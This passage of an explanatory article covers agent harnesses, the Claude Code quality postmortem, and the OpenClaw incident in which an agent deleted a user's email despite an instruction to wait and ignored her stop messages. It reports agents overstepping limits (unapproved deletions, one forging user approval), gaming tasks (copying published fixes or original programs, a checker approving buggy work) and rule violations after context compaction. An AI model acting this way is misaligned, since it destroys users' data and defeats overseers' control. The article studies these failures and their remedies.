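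Anthropic's remedy starts with a set-up agent, which runs only once. It writes a progress file for later sessions to add to, a script that starts the website, and a list of more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a reply. It initially marks every feature as failing. It also saves the project in Git, which records each version of the code.

In a talk, two members of Anthropic's staff went through what each later session does (Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*):

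1. Read the progress file.
2. Start the website and check that it still works.
3. Choose exactly one failing feature.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, save the new version in Git and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features still fail, hand over to a new session with an empty context window.

Choosing one feature at a time keeps a session from taking on too much, and the list defines "done", so a quick look at the website is not enough to judge the work finished. But the model itself still marks which features are done. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models overwrote JSON files less often than ordinary text files, though the format does not prevent them from doing so.

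The progress file and the feature list are external memory for one project. On the next project, the agent starts with a new list and makes the same mistakes unless the harness prevents them. People studied the agent's failures and wrote the procedure, as they did with the price check in Project Vend.

### Planner, builder and checker

Agents also tend to praise their own work. *Harness design for long-running application development*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes a harness that divides the job among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product description, leaving out most technical details because a mistake in them would spread to everything built later. A builder writes the code in stages. A separate checker clicks through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and grades each stage.

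Before each stage, the builder and the checker agree in writing on what the finished work must do. For one part of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. If any of the checker's grades falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the builder gets a list of faults to repair.

Unlike the chief executive in Project Vend, the checker tries out the product and sees things the builder has not seen. But early versions found real bugs and then reasoned their way to approving the work anyway. Anthropic's engineer read the logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with, and rewrote the checker's instructions over several rounds.

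Anthropic tested the harness by asking for a program for making retro video games. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 took 20 minutes and cost $9, according to a summary by the software company Nextpoint. With it, the same model took six hours and cost $200. The first program looked plausible, but its game characters did not respond to the keyboard. The second produced a working game, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the way in one level.

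The comparison rests on a single pair of runs, and the planner had turned the request into a more ambitious product with 16 features. The harness run also cost 22 times as much. For $200, Anthropic could have run the model alone 22 times and kept the best result, or let it continue working on the first attempt. The comparison shows that the harness can produce a working game, but not that dividing the work into roles was a better use of the money than either alternative.

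### What a stronger model made unnecessary

Anthropic removed parts of the harness as its models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it sensed that its context window was nearly full, a habit that Anthropic calls context anxiety. Compaction did not cure it, so the harness regularly started fresh sessions. With Opus 4.5 the habit had largely disappeared, and Anthropic let the agent work in one continuous session. (In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson date this change one model later, to Opus 4.6.)

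To simplify the harness further, the engineer first cut it back drastically, but he could no longer match the earlier results. He then began removing one part at a time to see what each contributed. Opus 4.6 came out while he was doing this. The new model could build for more than two hours without losing track of the task, so the division into stages was unnecessary. The checker now ran only after a complete build.

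The planner stayed, because without it the builder produced a program with fewer features. The checker also stayed, and in a test with a music production program it found that users could not drag audio clips along the timeline and that the record button did not work. That run took about four hours and cost $124. The program was a different one, so the lower price does not show how much the simplification saved.

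Anthropic found that with Opus 4.6, the checker was an unnecessary expense on easier jobs but still worth paying for on jobs at the limit of what the model could do alone. That limit changes with every new model.

### A lasting gain or a patch

These removals support the view that a harness is a patch for a model's current weaknesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that harnesses contain assumptions about what Claude cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date. By Opus 4.5, the fresh sessions had become "dead weight". Anthropic therefore designed its hosted agent service so that developers can replace the harness without disturbing the session record or the environment where the code runs.

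However, the March post predicts that useful work on harnesses will move to harder tasks instead of disappearing. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, the software engineer Osmani argues from his own experience that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found in leaderboard data on 18 models that the harness explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the model did. In extreme cases, changing the harness made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They expect harnesses to remain important or become more so. But most of their comparisons were between a harness designed for a particular benchmark and one general-purpose harness, so the size of the gain depends on how good the general-purpose harness was.

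METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared commercial harnesses with its own simpler ones (METR, 2026). Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) that an agent completes half the time. METR's ReAct harness is a plain loop of actions and results. In its Triframe harness, several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

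The test put the commercial products at some disadvantage because their developers expect users to check in occasionally. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although the test had no user. METR also said that its connections to the two products were rough, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might have done better. It ruled out a shortage of tokens as an explanation, because giving Claude Code four times as many barely changed the time horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* had argued that METR was underestimating the best coding agents by not testing them in commercial harnesses, but later added a correction that cited this comparison.

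### Newer measurements

Agents vary from run to run, so a difference between two harnesses may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested for this by repeating runs with nothing changed. They used seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and has no compaction. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials that allowed it, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the published fix.

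On the 45 hardest tasks, switching to another harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and simply repeating a run also changed 13%. If a share $f$ of $n$ tasks changes outcome between two runs, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the standard deviation of the difference in success rate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

With $f = 0.13$ and $n = 45$, $\sigma$ is 5.4 percentage points, so two identical runs will often differ by five points. With 445 tasks, $\sigma$ is 1.7 points. Many published gains from a new harness are too small for a 45-task test to detect reliably.

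No harness was consistently the best. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code led by only 2 points. Some combinations of harness and model showed real differences, but in opposite directions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with one Qwen model and, on the hardest tasks, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with a DeepSeek model. The cost of running the same model also depended on the harness, with differences ranging from less than 10% to a factor of three or four. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found an even larger gap on another benchmark, where tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

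More development does not guarantee a better harness either. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness. The share of solved tasks varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to almost 668,000 in the latest. Some of the variation in the success rate must be chance, since there were only 50 tasks and about 12% of them changed outcome between two runs of the same release.

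Other experiments found large effects under different conditions:

- Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a context window of only 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.
- Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used questions that require web searches and reading files. With Claude Opus 4.7, the best of three harnesses beat the worst by 28 points on the harder questions. The gap was 14 points if attempts that a software fault had disrupted counted as failures. The simplest harness also had different tools, which may account for part of it.
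- Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on ten models. For repairing bugs, a more complex harness helped weak models most. For larger and more open-ended jobs, such as writing a whole program, it could help strong models more, because weak ones could not make use of it.

The results went against Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their harness. These results and the findings of Hu and colleagues count against the idea that better models will make harnesses unimportant in general. But a strong model now gains little from an elaborate commercial harness when it repairs bugs with a large context window. None of these experiments repeated the kind of build that took six hours and cost $200, so the case for a planner and a checker still rests on Anthropic's examples.

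### Three changes to Claude Code

Even if the leading harnesses perform about equally well, a mistake in one of them can do considerable harm. In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become less capable. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, an account of what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

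| Change | Purpose | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a break | Faster and cheaper return to a session | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the standing instructions | Less wordy output | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

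The reasoning effort setting influences how long a model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, so the company made it the default. Users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic now calls the change the wrong tradeoff. It made this tradeoff deliberately, whereas the other two changes had effects it had not expected.

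The word limits were instructions to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic added them because Opus 4.7, released on the same day, tended to write at length. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations while removing individual lines from the instructions. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the limits.

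### The caching fault step by step

As with Codex, every request from Claude Code contains the conversation so far. Anthropic's servers keep the processed form of a recent prompt in a cache. If the next request starts with the same text, the servers process only what is new. After a period without activity, they delete the cached prompt to make room for others. When the user returns, the servers have to process the entire history again, which takes longer and uses up more of the user's allowance.

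The history includes Claude's earlier reasoning, which tells the model why it made each edit. Anthropic decided that after a break of more than an hour, Claude Code should leave out the old reasoning once, since the cache was gone anyway and a shorter prompt would be cheaper to process. After that, it was supposed to keep the full reasoning again. It went wrong as follows:

1. The user leaves a session for more than an hour and then sends a message.
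2. Claude Code asks the server to keep only the most recent block of reasoning and discard the earlier ones, as intended.
3. On the next turn, Claude Code should stop asking for this, but because of the bug it repeats the request on every turn until the session ends.
4. Claude therefore keeps losing the reasons for what it has just done. If the user sends a message while Claude is using a tool, this counts as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current step disappears.
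5. Each deletion changes the prompt, so it no longer matches the version in the cache, and the servers have to process more of the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Suppose Claude decides to keep an old function because another program still calls it. The history still shows that Claude opened both files and edited one, but the reason for keeping the function is gone. Two turns later, Claude thinks the function looks unused and deletes it. The agent seems forgetful to the user, though its weights haven't changed.

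The bug was in the harness code, $h$ in the opening formula. It removed reasoning the model had written for its own use, and the model responded as it always would to a context without that reasoning.

### Why reviews, tests and staff missed it

The change passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that ran a new session straight through would not trigger it. The fault also depended on how Claude Code, Anthropic's servers and the model's reasoning interacted, so a reviewer who saw only part of the code could easily overlook it.

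Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day, but often not the version customers get. An internal experiment with message queuing made the fault harder to reproduce. So did an unrelated change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Some customers normally work by returning to idle sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimates that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

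The investigators later gave the faulty code to an automatic reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the other relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic therefore plans to give its reviewer more of the surrounding code. This was an easier test than an ordinary review because the investigators already knew the code had a bug.

The small drop from the word limits was hard to detect because outcomes vary between identical runs. Suppose the 3% is three percentage points, and 13% of tasks change outcome between identical runs, as Liu and Han found on their hardest tasks. By the formula for $\sigma$, an evaluation that runs each version once per task would need about 1,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Few developers run that many tasks for every edit to their instructions.

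### How three faults looked like one decline

The three changes affected different people at different times. Users who had set the effort to high by hand avoided the first change but could still run into the caching fault. Starting a new session for every task prevented that fault, but users who did this probably had the lower effort. Between March 26 and April 7, a user with the default setting and a session left open overnight had both problems. For users who kept Claude Code up to date, none of the three changes was in effect from April 10 to April 16, and then the word limits arrived with a new model.

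The users' reports therefore did not point to a single cause. One user described shallow answers, another described forgetfulness, and a third noticed nothing. Users also complain when nothing has changed, and Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. Ben Sghaier and colleagues observe that users of coding agents usually blame the model when quality falls after an update. The timing of Opus 4.7 made it easy to blame the model for the third fault.

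Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the standing instructions, including tests of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. Anthropic also added a line to its own CLAUDE.md file to keep changes meant for one model from reaching others. That line is only a written rule, whereas a release system could enforce the evaluations by blocking any version that has not passed them.

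The promises do not resolve every complaint. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user objected that Anthropic publishes benchmark results and then changes the standing instructions behind them without telling customers. Another reported that the word limits were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them. Others noticed that Claude Code hands tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected.

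### What Laurenzo's logs add

The most detailed evidence from outside Anthropic came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, whose team had used more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once. On April 2 she published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 did the analysis. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the main result, the number of files that Claude read for each one it edited:

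| Period | Files read per edit |
|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 |

Claude also rewrote whole files more often instead of making small edits. Laurenzo's colleague Ben Vanik wrote a script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude continue. The script never fired before March 8, then fired 173 times in 17 days.

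InfoQ judges that the symptoms closely fit the three causes in the postmortem. The dates fit less well, because 3.8 of the total fall of 4.6 files per edit had already happened in the period that ended on March 7, and all but the last four days of that period came before the first change Anthropic admits. The table ends three days before the caching fault began and more than three weeks before the word limits, so only the lower reasoning effort can have contributed to these figures, and it can explain mainly the smaller, later part of the fall.

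Another possible cause is adaptive thinking, which the postmortem does not list. Anthropic introduced this feature with Opus 4.6, released in February, to let the model decide how long to think. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said it usually worked better than a fixed allowance. He also acknowledged that on some turns the model had not reasoned at all and had made things up, and said Anthropic was investigating. Adaptive thinking started on February 9, which fits Laurenzo's dates better than anything in the postmortem, but a match in timing is weak evidence.

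The postmortem does not confirm several of her other findings. She estimated that the length of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, using a data field whose size had closely tracked reasoning length in earlier logs. She also found that reasoning varied more by time of day after Anthropic began hiding it, with the worst results in the early evening in California. She suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, but the postmortem does not discuss variation by time of day. Some users who had already set the effort to high reported the same decline, which the first change cannot explain.

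The audit covers only one team, which was expanding its use of Claude Code at the time, and an agent may read fewer files per edit because its tasks have changed. Logs from a team whose tasks stayed constant would be stronger evidence. Still, the logs recorded a large change in how the agent worked, weeks before Anthropic found any of its three causes.

### Evaluating the model or the whole agent

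None of the three faults affected Anthropic's API, which other developers use to send requests directly to the model. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in early April, using their own harness and settings, would have got the same scores as in February. Those scores would have been correct for the model but misleading for people who used it in Claude Code. The faults also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, so some companies' products may have changed even though the companies themselves had changed nothing.

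The usual software tests don't close this gap. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that one release of Qwen Code used 52% more tokens per task than the previous day's release but solved the same share of tasks. Every drop in performance they documented had passed all the project's automated checks, because those checks tested whether the software ran, not how well the agent worked.

A change in ability does not necessarily make an agent less safe. Starace cites a study by Gringras of six models in four configurations, which found that the harness had little effect on safety scores when the question format stayed the same. But an agent that has lost its reasons for taking a precaution may undo it, and a test made of short, separate questions would not reveal this.

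To cover such cases, an evaluator has to test the product people use, with its default settings and in the states that occur in practice, including a session resumed the next morning. The result applies only to the version tested. Anthropic fixed the last of the three faults in version 2.1.116 on April 20, and when Liu and Han tested Opus 5.5 for their October paper, Claude Code had reached version 2.1.280. An outside evaluator cannot repeat a full set of tests at that pace, so logs from daily use, such as Laurenzo's, may give the earliest sign that an agent has changed, though in automated work there may be nobody reading them. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with the agent notices a drop in quality and corrects it, while in an automated process it may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

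## The deleted OpenClaw inbox and instructions lost in summaries

Compaction deliberately removes text from an agent's context, unlike the caching fault in Claude Code, which did so by mistake. The removed text can include a user's instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an AI agent had lost her instruction this way and started deleting her email.

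### Yue's account and the retellings

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini and directed with messages from her phone. For weeks it had worked well on a small test inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails without asking.

Her February 23 post about it had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026). Willison (2026) quotes what she wrote and describes her screenshots. One of the agent's commands was to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she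 ran to the Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ended the agent's processes there.

Later accounts disagree about how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that it had deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mentions hundreds of emails, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* mentions thousands. The posts that Willison quotes give no number, and the command in the screenshot spared recent emails and those on the keep list. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real.

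The explanation also comes from Yue, who wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* more cautiously describes this as something she believes. The screenshots show the deletions but not the summary the agent was working from, so the agent might still have had the instruction in its context and broken it, as Claude Code did in about a third of the functions in McMillan's experiment.

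Two details fit her diagnosis. The agent still had its keep list, which it needed for the task, but acted as if nobody had told it to wait. Tom's Hardware also reports that it was already archiving old email in other accounts when Yue added this inbox. A summary that described the whole job as clearing out old email would have been nearly right, but would have left out the instruction to wait in this inbox.

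### Why the stop messages had no effect

OpenClaw already had a stop command that worked as an enforced rule. If a user sent only the word "stop", the software aborted whatever the agent was doing. PC Gamer quotes a user who pointed this out to Yue afterwards. Her messages all contained other words, so the software treated them as ordinary text. Ordinary text can stop an agent only if the model reads it before the next action and then follows it. What Yue published doesn't show whether the model failed to read her messages in time or read them and didn't follow them.

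The developers soon extended the list of stop phrases. The Openclaw Newsletter listed the new version in the same issue as the news about Yue's inbox. According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), the software now also responds to "stop openclaw", "please stop", the exact words "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages. It ignores punctuation at the end of a phrase.

Two of Yue's three messages would now stop the run. The third, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the phrases in the notes. The phrase still has to be the whole message, probably because an instruction such as "stop showing me newsletters from this shop" would otherwise abort the run. But someone watching their email disappear is unlikely to remember which phrases count, and a stop button would not require them to.

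### How compaction works

OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a page of its documentation, describes a process that most agents share:

1. The session approaches the limit of the context window. In the agent software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compaction starts by default at 90% of the limit.
2. The harness may first remind the agent to save important notes to its memory files.
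3. A model receives the older messages and a request to summarise them.
4. The harness replaces the older messages with the summary and keeps the most recent ones word for word.
5. The agent continues from the summary and the recent messages. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

The request in step 3 largely determines what survives. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's standard wording, which asks for whatever will help the model make further progress on the task, such as the current state and the next steps. For an inbox, that means the account names, the emails already examined and the keep list. The summary may omit the instruction to wait because the agent can continue the task without it.

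An agent that obeys an instruction to wait also leaves little evidence of it in the session. The model can infer from a half-written program what the user wants built, but an undeleted email looks the same whether or not a rule protects it. If a summary omits the only sentence stating the rule, the model cannot recover the rule from the rest of the session.

Summaries are also very short. In tests by Wang and colleagues, compaction reduced 100,000-token conversations by a factor of 182 on average, to several hundred tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token conversations were nearly the same length. The longer a session runs before compaction, the smaller the share of it that fits in the summary.

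### The inbox again, with 460 emails

Wang and colleagues re-enacted the incident. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, mostly from the public archive of the energy company Enron. They instructed an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The delete tool had no approval check in software, so the instruction was the only protection. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going" that did not give permission to delete anything.

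The researchers made 20 compacted sessions and continued each with five different phrases, for 100 continuations. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. When the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, that number fell to 13.

The summary dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 continuations, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 (8%). The continuations used only 20 different summaries, so these percentages are rough.

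The experiment had no group that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction. Some agents might have started deleting at that stage anyway, once they had seen enough of the inbox. The drop from 30 failures to 13 is therefore better evidence than the rise from 0 to 30, because the groups with 30 and 13 failures had the same summaries and mailboxes and differed only in the reminder. In one of the 13 remaining failures, the agent wrote a sentence that looked like the user's approval and acted on it. In another, the agent asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

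The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible. It does not show what happened in her session.

### Company rules and trained refusals

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested rules an employer might set. Each scenario begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does a long stretch of harmless work before the user asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's last action breaks the rule. Seven models attempted each of nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

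With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs. Models that had never been given a rule took the prohibited action in 47% of runs, so compaction undid well over half of the rule's effect. Violation rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

Chen then sorted compacted runs on five of the models by whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents violated the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary included it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. Some of these runs contained planted text meant to make the summary omit the rule, since people can also cause such omissions deliberately.

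Swapping summaries between models helped show where the failures came from. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 93% with its own summaries and in 13% with GLM's. Chen concludes that the model writing the summary causes the failure, not the model acting on it. That slightly overstates the finding, because Claude broke the rule in only 33% of runs when given the same DeepSeek summaries. GLM also did badly with other software, breaking the rule in 70% of runs when LangMem, a widely available component for agent memory, handled the summarising.

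The type of rule mattered even more. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to a company, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only 6 points for rules against things like disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned in training to refuse many requests of the second kind, and compaction doesn't change their weights. A spending limit of $100 exists only in the context, so compaction mainly puts at risk the rules that developers add because they cannot retrain the model.

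The increase in violations also depended on where the rule was stored. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses exclude from compaction. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry in the conversation and 33 when it was in a tool's output.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When he varied the word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule at a limit of 300 words and 23% kept it at a limit of 15. The headline figure of 30% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

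### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues measured losses on a larger scale. They wrote 15 instructions that limit how an agent works without changing its goal, such as to draft emails but never send them, or to use metric units. They put each instruction at the start of 50 long histories, for a total of 750 instances, and did this for chats, work with tools, and web research. Another model judged whether the instruction was still in the compacted text, and it agreed with a human in all 50 cases that both checked.

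On average, 17% of the instructions survived. This is the simple average of 24 combinations of method and session type, with results from 0% to 98%, though a later paper cites it as a general survival rate. Six of the 24 used methods that write no summary and kept almost nothing, and without them the average is about 23%. The four open-weight combinations of model and prompt kept 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, kept 50% (in tests with longer histories). The chats were also made by joining many separate conversations, so an instruction at the top had little to do with what followed.

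Real sessions give a better picture. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. They found 269 instructions that still applied when compaction took place, and 81% of them were in the next summary. However, the losses were very uneven:

| Type of instruction | Missing from the summary |
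|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or change | 36.8% |

Yue's instruction to wait for approval is of the second or third type. If these figures held for her session, the summary would more likely than not have kept it. But a failure rate of over a third is high when nothing else prevents deletions, and a long session may be compacted many times.

### Ten compactions in a row

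Salle and colleagues studied the effect of repeated compaction using ProgramBench, a benchmark where an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. To prevent cheating, the agent is given three rules: it may not copy the original program, may not use the internet, and has to write its own implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.41 after the fifteenth.

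If each compaction independently removed a third of the remaining rules, the share left after ten would be

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.017$$

or less than 2%. In fact 1.07 of the three rules remained, which is 36%. The losses are therefore not independent. Most of the damage comes early. Between the first and the tenth compaction, the average number of surviving rules fell from 2.08 to 1.07, which works out at a loss of only about 7% each time.

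One reason is that each summary builds on the previous one. Once a rule is in a summary under a heading such as "Instructions", it is easy to copy into the next, but a lost rule can't be restored because later summaries have no source for it. Differences between models affect the average in the same way. If a third of all runs lost every rule at once and the rest never lost any, a third of the rules would be missing after the first compaction and still only a third after the tenth.

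Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 compactions per run and Opus 4.6 about five, so the averages for late compactions mostly describe the models that omit the most rules. This change in the mix of models probably explains part of the increase over time from one missing rule to two.

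### Deleted rules and faded rules

An agent can also neglect a rule that is still in its context, especially when the context is long. In the opening formula, this fading means that the rule is still in $k$ but has less influence on the output $a$, whereas deletion removes the rule from $k$. Both look like forgetting to the user, but they have different remedies. A larger context window prevents deletion by making compaction unnecessary, but it may make fading worse.

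Chen used GLM-5.1 to separate the effect of a missing rule from the effect of context length. The model never broke the rule when it was present in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Length did not cause these violations, but 5,900 tokens is short for an agent, so the test doesn't show whether length matters in longer histories.

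Wang and colleagues compared the two effects at about 100,000 tokens. They let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to requests that tested six of their instructions, and counted how often it complied:

| What the model had in its context | Complied |
|---|---|
| Full history, without the instruction | 27.8% |
| Full history, with the instruction at the start | 73.4% |
| Summary of that history | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the instruction added at the end | 99.7% |

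The model nearly always complied when the instruction came at the end of a short context. Moving the instruction to the start of a long history lowered compliance by about 26 percentage points (fading). Compacting that history lowered it by another 42 points (deletion), leaving it hardly higher than if the model had never received the instruction. Deletion did more harm, but fading was also substantial for this model. Newer models with larger context windows may handle long contexts better.

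### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

These failures can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged, so developers take longer to notice them. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three long benchmarks and set compaction to start at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Lower thresholds led to many more compactions, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Only GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse, and only on a benchmark that involves reproducing research papers, where it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

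In these benchmarks, the goal never changes and the agent's work is saved in files, so after compaction the agent can open its half-finished program and see what is missing. But those files don't include the ban on using the internet. The score is only the share of tests that the program passes, so an agent that forgot the ban and downloaded the original program could score higher.

However, the cheating that Salle and colleagues found started before the first compaction, when the agents still had all three rules in context, so lost rules did not explain it. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary, so the cheating may have caused some of the losses.

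To detect the problem, a benchmark would need instructions that exist only in the conversation, preferably ones that change along the way, and a score that counts violations. Yue's test inbox had the same weakness as the benchmarks. The agent succeeded for weeks on an inbox with little text, but the real inbox contained much more.

### Storing rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask for better summaries, but this helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence telling the summarising model to preserve every lasting instruction, the share of these instructions kept in chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. OpenClaw's prompt already has a heading for constraints and preferences. Salle and colleagues also prompted their models to include constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped the rules.

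Storing instructions separately works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list. After compaction, the harness attached the list to the end of the summary. This preserved 90–95% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

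Chen had the harness copy each rule word for word into a protected store and put it back into the context after every compaction. In his main test, this cut violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. The agents did not become too cautious either, carrying out 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the full history. A rule that appears on its own, close to the request, may be easier to apply correctly.

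The list depends on the small model recognising that an instruction is lasting. The model did worst on instructions about which actions the agent may take, the type that Yue gave, and missed about 12% of them. In the published design, it only adds to the list, so an instruction that the user later withdraws could stay in force. Chen's method also requires someone to have stated the rule in words, so it does not cover expectations that the user never thought to mention.

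Preserving a rule perfectly does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations even though the user had just repeated the instruction. An approval check in software would have blocked those deletions, whereas a list of rules only ensures that the rules are in the model's input.

After deleting the emails, Yue's agent told her she had a right to be upset and saved her instruction as a permanent rule in MEMORY.md, according to Tom's Hardware. This is also a form of separate storage, and it protects the rule if the harness reloads the file after each compaction. The memory entries in Chen's test were part of the ordinary conversation, so they were lost almost as often as the user's instructions.

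### Saving the history or cutting it without rewriting

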